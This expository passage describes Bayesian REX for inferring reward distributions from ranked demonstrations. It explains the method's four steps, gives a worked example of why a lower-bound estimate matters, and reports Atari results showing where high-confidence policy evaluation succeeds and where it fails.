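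The bound also applies only to runs like those in the test, which is why Tien and colleagues' reward models could pass a far larger test and still produce policies that failed. Some of the judge's time is better spent comparing rollouts of the finished policy with demonstrations. If the judge prefers the policy's run in ten out of ten independent pairs, the same calculation gives a true preference rate of at least 74%, and this figure describes the policy itself.

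### Many rewards instead of one

T-REX fits a single reward, so it doesn't show how many other rewards would have fitted the ranking equally well. Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, keeps a large sample of them. The method has four steps.

1. Train a network on the demonstrations to summarize each game screen as 64 numbers. The network learns to predict the player's actions, the next screen and the time between two screens, to reconstruct the screen, and to order the ranked runs as in T-REX.
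2. Freeze the network, and define the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers.
3. Draw a long series of possible weights, each a small random change from the last, keeping changes according to how well they explain the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.
4. Run the policy in question, add up its 64 numbers over each run, and calculate its return under every sampled reward. Report the average, and also the value that 95% of the sampled rewards exceed.

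Freezing the network makes this fast, because the 64 totals for each demonstration are calculated only once, and testing a new set of weights then takes a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. An older Bayesian method would have needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics card for each sample.

A small example shows why the lower value is useful. Suppose the ranked runs contain no collisions and two rewards fit them equally well. Both give 0.9 per unit of progress, but one adds 0.4 for each collision and the other subtracts 0.4. A policy with 10 units of progress and no collisions scores 9 under both. A policy with 12 units and 20 collisions scores 18.8 under the first and 2.8 under the second. The second policy's average of 10.8 is higher than 9, but its worst case is much lower.

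In small grid worlds, Bayesian REX with more than five ranked, imperfect demonstrations did as well as the older method with the same number of perfect ones. On Atari, the researchers gave it the same twelve demonstrations as T-REX and trained policies on the average of the sampled rewards. These policies beat the best demonstration on all five games tested and beat T-REX on three.

They then used it to evaluate policies of known quality, including a policy that did nothing and agents they had partly trained on the true score.

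| Game and policy | Average predicted return | Value exceeded by 95% of rewards | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weakest agent | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider, strongest agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest agent | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Breakout, strongest agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
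| Breakout, policy trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

On Beam Rider, the policy that did nothing had the highest average return across the sampled rewards. Its game ran for almost 100,000 steps until the emulator stopped it, so a tiny positive reward per step added up. That tiny reward varied between samples, and the differences also added up, which made the policy's low-end estimate very poor.

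On Breakout, the check gave the idle policy a better lower value than the weakest agent, even though that agent scored some points. It gave the worst lower value of all to by far the best policy, which had a true score of 401, so a cautious user would have rejected that policy. The policy's play was unlike anything in the demonstrations, the best of which scored 32. The researchers suggest that the ranking hadn't ruled out that only the lower rows of bricks should be hit. The lower value therefore partly measures how unfamiliar a policy's play is.

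Adding two rollouts to the ranking corrected this. The researchers ranked one from the good policy above all twelve demonstrations and one from the idle policy below them. After recalculation, the good policy's lower value rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. Both rollouts came from policies whose predicted returns were high and uncertain, so the researchers were actively selecting comparisons by hand.

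Bayesian REX also ranked human play correctly, including a Beam Rider player who moved and fired but avoided hitting enemies. On Enduro, it ranked four driving styles in the right order, with a driver who rammed other cars last. But the lower value was negative even for the good driver. The average prediction for a driver who repeatedly passed cars and then let them pass was only 7% below the good driver's, although the true scores were 44 for that driver and 177 for the good one.

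The 95% guarantee holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the 64 learned numbers and the judge's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the learned numbers don't reflect some kind of damage, none of the sampled rewards will either, and a policy that causes that damage can still have a high lower bound on its value.
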